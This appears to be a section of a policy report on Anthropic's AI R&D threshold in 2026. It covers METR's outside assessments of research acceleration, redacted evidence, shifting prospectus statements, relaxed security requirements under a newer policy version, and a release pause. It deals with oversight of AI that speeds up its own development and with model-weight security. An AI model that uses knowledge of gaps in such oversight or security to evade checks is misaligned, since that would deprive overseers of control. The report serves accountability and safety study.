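GovAI, a research organisation, thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports useful for transparency but noted that they still depend largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It thought it better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate measures to compensate.

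### The AI research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI capabilities could improve at double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic must also compare the new rate with the rate during the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed significantly to the work.

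Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The AI R&D-5 threshold in version 2.2 also uses this standard, but the two thresholds measure progress differently. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because progress may not rise in proportion to their output.

The evaluation organisation METR received a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

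According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post about AI that speeds up its own development, METR published an estimate at the same time that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. The post also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

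Even with this access, METR could not determine with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A 1.3-fold acceleration would be well short of it, and a threefold one far beyond it. Anthropic had encountered the same problem with biological weapons. Here the company made a formal determination despite the uncertainty.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report within weeks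 on where Anthropic stood against its policy and on new steps to strengthen safety and security.

METR has done the most thorough outside check of how Anthropic applies a threshold, but that check covered the pace of research. METR did not test whether an outsider or an employee could steal the weights.

Anthropic's statements changed within days. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing with the company's safety publications. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress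 and what it expected from future models.

Zinner pointed out that both statements could be true, because one was about a single model and the other about the direction of Anthropic's research. The difference still matters because a model past the threshold can trigger a full outside review. If the company has met the threshold but none of its existing models has, it is unclear whether that review is already required.

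Under version 2.2, Anthropic could reach the AI R&D-5 threshold through either a projected or an observed doubling. It would then have needed at least ASL-4 security, and it expected that it might need a higher standard. Under version 3.4, meeting the corresponding threshold does not oblige the company to reach any particular level of security. It must pursue its research projects and monitoring plans, while SL4 remains a recommendation for the industry.

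In February, Anthropic had argued that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5, RAND's highest security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for automated AI research, so the difficulty of SL5 does not prove that Anthropic was unable to meet its own recommendation. To its credit, the company declined to define ASL-4 so loosely that it could comply easily. It could also have kept the requirement and accepted a pause if it was not ready, but it feared that pausing while others continued would leave less careful developers in the lead.

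On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost even when no fixed rule forces it to. But pausing general release does not by itself protect a model from theft, because the weights exist as soon as Anthropic has trained it.
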